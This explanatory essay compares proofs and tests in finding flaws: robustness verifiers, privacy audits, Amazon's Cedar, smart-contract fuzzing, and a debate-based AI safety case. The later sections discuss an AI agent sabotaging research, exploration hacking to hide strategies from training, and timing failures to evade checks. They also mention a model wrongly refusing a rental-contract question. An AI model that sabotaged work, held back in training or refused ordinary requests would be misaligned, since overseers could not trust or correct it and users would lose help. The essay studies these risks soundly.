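|---|---|---|
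| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet pictures | 39 | 35 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 47 | 38 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 0 |

On ordinary questions, the attack found most or all of the known failures. It missed nine of the 47 in the aircraft networks, a serious gap in a safety-critical system. SoundnessBench is a special case because its designers hid counterexamples where standard attacks would have trouble finding them, though α,β-CROWN still found 45. An untrustworthy builder might hide a flaw from testers in the same way, so verifiers may be most valuable when the network's builder can't be trusted.

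The comparison has two weaknesses. Several verifiers also run attacks, so the extra failures can't all be credited to formal reasoning. And a skilled attacker would try more than one standard attack program, as the thirteen broken defences showed.

Verifiers can also settle cases where an attack finds no adversarial example. For CIFAR-100, the attack found none in 167 of 200 cases. α,β-CROWN proved that none exists in 127 of those, which left 40 undecided.

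### Differential privacy

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. An attacker might, for instance, work out that a certain patient's record was in a hospital's data set. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn in this way. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in one person's record, and let $M$ be a training method that uses randomness. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

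$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy. If $\varepsilon = 0.21$ and $\delta$ is negligible, no result is more than 1.23 times as likely with a person's record as without it. If $\varepsilon = 2.79$, a result could be about 16 times as likely.

Training methods usually achieve this by limiting how much each record can affect each training step and then adding random noise. A mathematician can prove an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ from the amount of noise. An auditor works from the other side by attacking the method. The auditor trains some models with a certain record and some without it, then tries to tell them apart. If TPR is the share of models with the record that the auditor correctly identifies, and FPR is the share of models without it that the auditor wrongly picks out, then differential privacy requires

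$$\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

An attack that exceeds this limit proves that the claimed $\varepsilon$ is too low.

### A privacy guarantee that failed its audit

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a new training method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its designers had published a proof and code, and claimed $\varepsilon = 0.21$ with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for a model that recognised 98.9% of handwritten digits. This was about 30 times better than any earlier method.

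The auditors trained 100,000 models on the standard set of digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled picture. Their attack correctly identified 4,922 of the models trained with the extra picture and wrongly flagged 174 of the others. If the claim had been true, the attack should have correctly identified at most about 216. After allowing for chance, the auditors concluded that $\varepsilon$ was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

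The mistake was in the program. Each training step averaged over a batch of 4,096 pictures, so the programmers divided the limit on each picture's influence by 4,096. But the program applied the limit after averaging, so the limit should not have been divided. A single picture could have 4,096 times as much influence as the program assumed, and the noise was too weak by the same factor. The designers accepted the finding and increased the noise, which made the model much less accurate. The missing noise was therefore probably a large part of why the method had looked so good.

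Tramèr and colleagues trained far more models than they needed. They say that 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. An even simpler check would have been to compare the size of each training step with the largest size the stated limit allowed, which would also have caught the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar errors.

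An audit cannot confirm a guarantee, because the guarantee is supposed to hold for every record and every attack. If this attack had failed, the auditors would have learned only that it found no leak for this picture. The figure of 2.79 is only a lower limit, and a better attack might have shown a much larger leak.

### Cheaper audits and their blind spots

Large models are too expensive to train a thousand times, so researchers have looked for ways to audit a single training run. An auditor can take 1,000 test records, toss a coin to decide whether to include each one, train the model once, and then guess which records were included. If the training satisfies $\varepsilon = 0.21$ and $\delta = 0$, the auditor can guess at most about 55% correctly on average. Getting 600 of the 1,000 right would be strong evidence that the training leaks more than these values allow.

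But auditing a single run can miss leaks that auditing many runs would catch. Suppose a program fully reveals one of 1,000 records and perfectly protects the rest. The auditor would be sure about one record and have to guess the other 999, so close to 50% of its answers would be correct. Auditing many runs with and without the revealed record would expose the leak. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies this weakness and whether letting the auditor skip records helps. For some methods, the lower limit on $\varepsilon$ from a single run stays below the true value however much data the auditor uses.

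Most auditing tools examine only a program's inputs and outputs. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that this does not work well for modern private programs, which chain together many parts. It proposes a kind of debugger that also examines the inside of the program, so developers can check for privacy mistakes as they write the code.

### Which flaws did each side catch?

Attacks exposed the missing noise in Backpropagation Clipping, the false assumption of exact arithmetic, the poor match between pixel distance and human sight, and flaws in the 2017–2020 defences. Formal analysis found fewer flaws, but it found some that a standard attack had missed, as in the aircraft networks. It could also prove that certain attacks were impossible.

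Neither Ghiasi and colleagues nor the privacy auditors found a mistake in a theorem. The privacy dispute was easy to settle because both sides accepted the same definition of privacy. When the audit gave a higher $\varepsilon$ than the proof allowed, there had to be a bug. In robustness, an attack can succeed without contradicting a proof because the two use different definitions of a small change.

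## Which finds more when both are used, and how can they be combined?

Few projects have used proofs and tests on the same system and recorded what each one found. The fullest record comes from Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. It shows that the two methods depend on each other, so the number of flaws each one finds is hard to compare. When neither method finds a flaw, it also matters how much confidence each one adds, because a proof and a set of tests can share a mistake.

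### Four bugs and twenty-one

An application uses Cedar policies to decide who may see or change what. Each policy either permits or forbids something, and a request succeeds only if at least one "permit" policy applies to it and no "forbid" policy does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon wrote most of the system twice. One version is a simple 1,673-line model in Lean, and the team proved properties of it, such as that a "forbid" always overrides a "permit". The other is the product, about 15,700 lines of Rust without proofs.

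To check whether the two versions agreed, the team ran millions of randomly generated policies and requests through both. They also tested some properties of the Rust code directly, such as whether printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

Several of the bugs involved Cedar's validator, which checks policies before anyone uses them. A policy it approves should never fail because it attempts a meaningless operation, such as testing whether one user is less than another.

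| What the team was doing | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proving that the validator always finishes | 1 |
| Proving that the validator keeps its promise | 3 |
| Comparing the Rust code with the Lean model | 10 |
| Printing or formatting policies and reading them back | 8 |
| Testing the validator's promise on random policies | 3 |

The proofs led to four bugs and the tests to 21, but these counts aren't directly comparable. Eight of the 21 were in code for printing, formatting and reading policies, which had no Lean model, so no proof could have found them. Two of those eight only made a formatting tool drop people's comments.

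Ten more came from comparing the Rust code with the Lean model. The team wrote that model as a readable specification, both to prove things about it and to test the Rust code against it, so the formal work contributed to these findings too. At least one of the ten was a mistake in the model, which rejected a valid internet address. Two others were only differences in names, such as "lt" versus "lessThan".

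The order of work also affected the totals. The tests found the three bugs in the validator's guarantee before anyone had finished the proof. If the proof had come first, it might have found some of them, and the totals would have been closer.

One of the four bugs that the proof found made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random tests missed it because they were extremely unlikely to produce such an input. It is one of nine bugs that Disselkoen and colleagues list as missed by testing. Three of the nine needed inputs that the generator almost never produced, three involved badly formed files that it did not try to produce, and three were in functions that the random tests never called. Most of these were also in code that no proof covered, so the two methods together still missed them.

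The number of tests can also be misleading. At one stage, the team's random policies reached every line of the code under test, but more than a third of the conditions in those policies were simply "true" or "false", which tests very little. A new generator cut that share to about a tenth. Amazon has kept the combined method, and *SymCert*, a later paper on tools for analysing Cedar policies, describes the same mixture of Lean proofs and random comparison.

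### A fuzzer repeats two discoveries

For its 2024 post *Why fuzzing over formal verification?*, the security firm Trail of Bits used a fuzzer to look for two bugs that other people had already found with a formal prover. Both bugs were in smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain.

One contract manages DAI, a digital currency that people create by borrowing. The contract's most basic rule is that the total debt equals the total DAI. It calculates each debt by multiplying an amount by a rate, so if the rate is zero, the debt counts as zero whatever the amount. Running a set-up function while the rate is zero changes the rate, and debt appears without any matching DAI. The contract had been in use for four years before a prover found this flaw. Trail of Bits wrote the same rule as a test, and its fuzzer, Echidna, found a violation in less than a minute on an ordinary computer.

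The other bug, which Echidna found within minutes, was in Compound, a lending service. Compound records which assets a borrower has put up as security in a row of 16 bits, one for each asset. The contract checked for an asset using a number with only eight bits, so it could not detect assets recorded in the upper half of the row. A borrower with plenty of security could therefore appear to have too little, and the contract would let someone seize and sell the borrower's assets.

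A cheap fuzzer could have found both bugs, but Trail of Bits already knew which rules could fail, so the results do not show that a team without that knowledge would have found them. Hindsight matters less for the DAI bug, because DAI's designers regarded the rule as fundamental and anyone could have tested it during those four years. The firm also chose only bugs that a prover had found, so the comparison could not show how many bugs a fuzzer finds that a prover would miss. Trail of Bits sells rule-writing as a service and uses fuzzing for most of its audits.

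Trail of Bits also says it had trouble finding public examples of bugs that only formal verification caught. That is weak evidence, because far fewer people use provers than fuzzers. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of software for Monad, another blockchain, found bugs that leading AI models missed in the company's trials. This is also a company's account of its own work, and it compares provers with AI models rather than fuzzers.

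### Cost and order

Trail of Bits advises developers to start with fuzzing and to use a prover only for important rules that remain in doubt, mainly because proving something about a complicated program takes rare skills and the solver may run out of time. Engineers may also have to rewrite the code, replace the difficult parts with simplified summaries, or consider only a fixed number of passes through a loop. The proof then applies to the rewritten or simplified version, so somebody has to check that this version matches the original.

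The effort needed for a proof varies a great deal with what people want to prove. In Cedar, the part of the model that evaluates policies and decides on requests has 897 lines, and its proofs took only 347 lines. The validator's model has 532 lines, but its proofs took 4,686, about nine for each line of the model.

Lack of skill is already a weaker reason to avoid provers than when the firm made this argument, because AI agents now write long proofs with little help, as they did for Philipp's certificate checkers. But good rules still have to be written, and Trail of Bits estimates that this is 80% of the work, whichever tool then checks them.

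It still makes sense to fuzz first, because there is little point in trying to prove a rule that a fuzzer can break in a minute. But fuzzing first makes the later proof look less productive, because the fuzzer has already found the easy bugs. A fair comparison would give two teams the same code, rules and budget, keep each team's results from the other, and weigh bugs by the harm they could do. Neither Cedar nor the smart contracts provides such a comparison.

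### Two arguments for the same claim

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) consider the claim that a program fails on fewer than one use in 1,000. They calculate how much more confident people should be in this claim when a proof succeeds and tests find nothing than when they have only one of those results.

The proof depends on the specification, and the tests depend on the oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether a result is right. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumption that the proof will succeed even if the specification is wrong, and that the tests will find no failures if the oracle is wrong. The remaining doubt is the probability that the claim is false despite the good results.

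In one example, the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong. There is a 10% chance that both are wrong, compared with 4% if the two were independent. A successful proof alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and 4,602 clean tests alone leave 7.4%. Together they leave 6.2%, so the proof adds very little to the tests. Multiplying 12% by 7.4% would give 0.9%, about a seventh of the correct figure.

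Another example is much more encouraging, since each argument alone leaves a doubt of 12% and the two together leave 4.5%. Littlewood and Wright's figures imply that the oracle is more likely to be wrong when the specification is right (62%) than when the specification is wrong (29%), although they present this as a case where the two tend to be wrong together. It is hard to see why, in practice, an oracle would be wrong more often when the specification is right, so the large improvement is a poor guide to what most projects can expect.

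This link has a large effect in a third calculation, where the specification again has a 20% chance of being wrong but the proof contains no mistakes. The remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, about 450 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

Clean test results can even make people less confident. In one example, an assessor begins 99.6% sure of the claim, sees 17,921 tests without a failure, and ends up only 67% sure. The assessor had expected the program to fail about once in 2,500 uses, which is good enough for the claim but should have produced about seven failures in the tests. When none appeared, the assessor's probability that the oracle was wrong rose from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright found this example by a computer search for strange cases and take no view on whether real experts hold such beliefs.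 Still, a tester who expects a chatbot to fail now and then, and sees a perfect score, should check that the test is working.

### One wrong specification

A simpler formula comes from work on nuclear safety. The British power station Sizewell B has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor on its own. One is complicated, with about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is so simple that it may have no design flaws.

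Engineers cannot just multiply the failure rates of two such systems, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by using the probability that the simple system has any flaw, instead of its failure rate. Whether a flaw exists does not depend on how difficult a particular input is. If $P_A$ is the chance that the complicated system fails when needed and $P_B$ is the chance that the simple one has a flaw, the chance that both fail is at most $P_A \times P_B$.

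But nobody knows these two numbers exactly, and a misunderstanding about what the reactor needs would make both of them higher. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for causes that affect both systems, and assume that such a cause would make both fail. The limit becomes

$$C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ now leave out the shared causes. They suggest a value of one in 100,000 for $C$, based on a limit in British nuclear practice. If $P_A$ is one in 10,000 and $P_B$ is one in 100, the product is only one in a million, and shared causes make up about 90% of the total. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, return to the problem that an assessor's opinions about the two systems may be linked.

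Littlewood and Rushby derived their formula for two machines, but similar arithmetic works for two arguments. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a proof about an AI safety method is misleading, and a 10% chance that the tests are. If the two are independent, the chance that both are misleading is $0.05 \times 0.10$, or 0.5%.

Now suppose that 3 percentage points of each figure come from the same wrong specification. If the specification is right, the remaining doubts are $0.02/0.97$, about 2.1%, for the proof and $0.07/0.97$, about 7.2%, for the tests. The total is

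$$0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.021 \times 0.072 \approx 0.031,$$

or about 3.1%, six times as much as before. Better tests hardly help. Even if the team cut the doubt about the tests from 10% to 4%, the total would still be about 3.0%. Cutting the shared part from three points to one, without improving either argument otherwise, would bring it down to about 1.4%.

Testers should therefore define correctness independently of the specification they are testing. Trail of Bits ran a fuzzer on the same rule that a prover had used, and this guarded against errors in the prover but not in the rule. Similarly, the tests that compare Cedar's Lean model with its Rust code cannot reveal a mistake that both share.

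Those tests did once lead the team to question what they wanted. A single character on the screen can take up several units in a computer's memory, and the two versions measured the length of text differently. The team noticed the problem only because of this difference. They discussed which measure was right, decided that the feature would confuse users, and dropped it.

Amazon had a more independent standard for another project. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes a new engine for deciding access requests, which Amazon's engineers wrote in the verification language Dafny and then converted to Java. To check that the specification matched the old system's behavior, they compared results on about $10^{15}$ samples from real use. The people who wrote the specification had not invented those samples or the old system's answers to them. But agreement shows only that the new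 engine behaves like the old one, and both could still be wrong.

An AI oversight protocol has no old system to copy. Its testers can instead ask people who have not read the specification to judge what the AI system did, or ask a separate team to plant flaws in it. Both methods need more human work than an automatic comparison, and people at the same company may still share assumptions.

### A safety case for debate

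A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and military equipment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system. Geoffrey Irving and his three co-authors all worked at the British government's AI Security Institute.

They imagine a company using a slightly superhuman AI agent to do AI research. The agent works for, say, 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends out a research paper. The company wipes the data centre before the next run. The agent might sabotage the research, for instance by inventing results. To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate and keeps using debate to check and retrain it while it works.

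The argument has four claims, and each depends on a different mixture of evidence.

| Claim | Proof or theory | Other evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play debate well. | Players with realistic computing power can reach the best strategies. | Scores have stopped rising, and the agent is not holding back. | Nobody knows how to check reliably for holding back. |
| Playing well leads to mostly correct answers. | A short debate gives nearly the same answer as an exhaustive one. | In trial debates, people's judgements match known answers. | People may make the same mistake repeatedly. |
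| The agent stays accurate in use. | Continued training can limit the total harm. | The company has set up the retraining properly. | One very harmful error could come before retraining. |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster. | Too many errors in one run are unlikely. | Experts have analysed how sabotage could happen. | Small errors could add up over many runs. |

The exhaustive debate in the second row is imaginary, because following every argument and counterargument to the end and asking a person to judge each one would take far too much work. The theorem would show that a real debate, which follows only one line of argument, gives nearly the same answer. The exhaustive debate is in effect the specification of a correct answer. The theorem would not show that the exhaustive debate's answers are true, and the whole case depends on their being true.

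Buhl and colleagues found a possible flaw in this specification. A debater could use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. If people judge only the small pieces at the end, each piece may look right even though the whole argument is wrong. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, does not prevent this.

They also left the evidence for stability blank. Stability is the condition that small errors in an argument's parts don't overturn its conclusion. They conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

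Even with much better evidence, an argument with four necessary claims would be fragile. If each claim were 95% certain and the doubts were independent, the chance that all four held would be only 81%. To be 99% sure of all four, the company would have to be about 99.75% sure of each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which analyses part of a case about misuse in cyberattacks, conjectures that such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future. It suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might help, the idea Littlewood and Wright studied.

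Some safety engineers dislike how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI safety cases tend to justify a finished system, whereas other industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism is fair when a company writes a safety case just before a release. It applies less to the debate outline, which describes a system nobody has built and is mainly meant to show what research is missing.

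### Turning assumptions into experiments

The 2025 research agenda of the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) alignment team lists experiments on the assumptions in the debate outline. Researchers would test stability by making small changes to the answers that people or AI systems give and seeing whether the conclusions change. They would also collect questions on which obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can locate, might win, to learn how common such arguments are. These experiments could show that a correct theorem is of little practical use, which checking its proof could not show.

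Another experiment resembles planting errors in a program. One team would train harmful goals into a model by a method of its choice. A second team would apply the safety method without knowing what the first had done, and the researchers would measure how much of the bad behaviour remained. This test would be more independent than most because the second team's success would not depend on its own idea of what a harmful goal looks like.

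The hardest assumption to test is that a model does not hold back during training. A model might avoid a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Suppose a debater could make a good argument against its opponent but always withholds it to keep people from learning of it. Its scores will level off, just as they would if it had run out of better arguments.

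One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's score falls a lot, the earlier training missed something. If the score hardly changes, this is some evidence that the frozen debater was not holding back. But a steady score could be misleading, because the second debater might avoid the same arguments as the first, particularly if both are copies of one model.

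### What is an asymptotic guarantee?

UK AISI wants a kind of theorem it calls an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a system will meet a specification if its training has enough resources, such as time, good human judgements and a large enough network. It is a compromise between experiments on today's models, which the institute thinks may be too weak to show that future models are safe, and proofs about a whole trained model, which it thinks may be too hard.

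In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the agenda, Pfau divides the work between the two methods. A proof would show that debaters who have reached their best strategies are honest. Measurements would then show that training has reached those strategies, or come close. This division is sensible because nobody can predict the course of training by reasoning alone or test every answer a model might give.

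A theorem may show that training succeeds after "enough" time without saying how long that is, and it could be too long to be practical for any company. One reason Buhl and colleagues mention is that a model may know something from experience, as a chess player recognises a good position, and turning that knowledge into a step-by-step argument could take an enormous number of steps.

These guarantees also allow a small error rate $\varepsilon$, and the risk depends heavily on which errors occur. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and sabotage takes ten harmful actions in the same run. If the errors are random, the chance of sabotage in a given run is about one in nine million. But the same average allows 1,000 harmful actions over 1,000 runs, and an agent that could choose when to misbehave might take them all in a single run.

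The debate outline's safeguards against this are retraining the agent frequently, limiting what it can do in one run, and wiping the data centre afterwards. UK AISI acknowledges that the worst case is an AI system that controls its own failures. A proof about averages does not rule out that case, and tests for random errors would probably miss it.

### "A thousand experiments"

In 2026, Irving and other researchers from UK AISI joined researchers from Timaeus, an organisation that studies how neural networks learn, to found Resolution. It hopes to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Its founders say a proof is "worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which research directions look promising. They also say their theories and proofs will be "toy", and that another experiment could always add to the confidence a proof provides.

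The two statements are compatible, but the first is too general, because how many experiments a proof is worth depends on where the flaw is. A proof exposed an endless loop in Cedar's validator that millions of random tests had missed, but no proof about the Lean model would have helped find the eight bugs in printing, formatting and reading policies.

Resolution aims to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, rather than for real neural networks, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. If the assumptions hold only roughly, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the real system. It may still be useful for comparing designs, because a training method that fails even in a simple, favourable model needs a good explanation of why it would work in a real system.

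Resolution also expects AI agents to do much of its research, and it wants to use theory and experiments as separate checks for the agents' mistakes. This will help most if the two checks don't miss the same mistakes. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a machine can check a proof. A machine cannot as easily check whether the agents have chosen a useful theorem to prove.

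The big AI companies mostly rely on experiments. Irving thinks they have good reasons to, because experiments have worked in machine learning for decades and the companies can study the most advanced models, which are the closest anyone has to future systems. He recalls disagreeing in about 2018 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving was less sure of this and remains so.

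Irving's example is Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Newer models generalise better, but Irving says one recently refused to answer his question about a rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack.

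These anecdotes are not conclusive, and other evidence favours the companies. Anthropic found in experiments that training a model to give ethical advice also improved its behaviour in quite different tests, which no theorem had predicted. Experiments also showed that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers about other subjects. A company that had waited for a theory would have missed both effects.

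Irving mainly objects that all this evidence comes from models people can still supervise. Systems far more capable than people might behave differently, and nobody can run experiments on them yet. The companies test the closest models they have. Resolution wants to add simple mathematical models of the much stronger systems and small experiments that imitate the problems those systems could cause. Irving says the companies "might be right", and he wants people to pursue both approaches.
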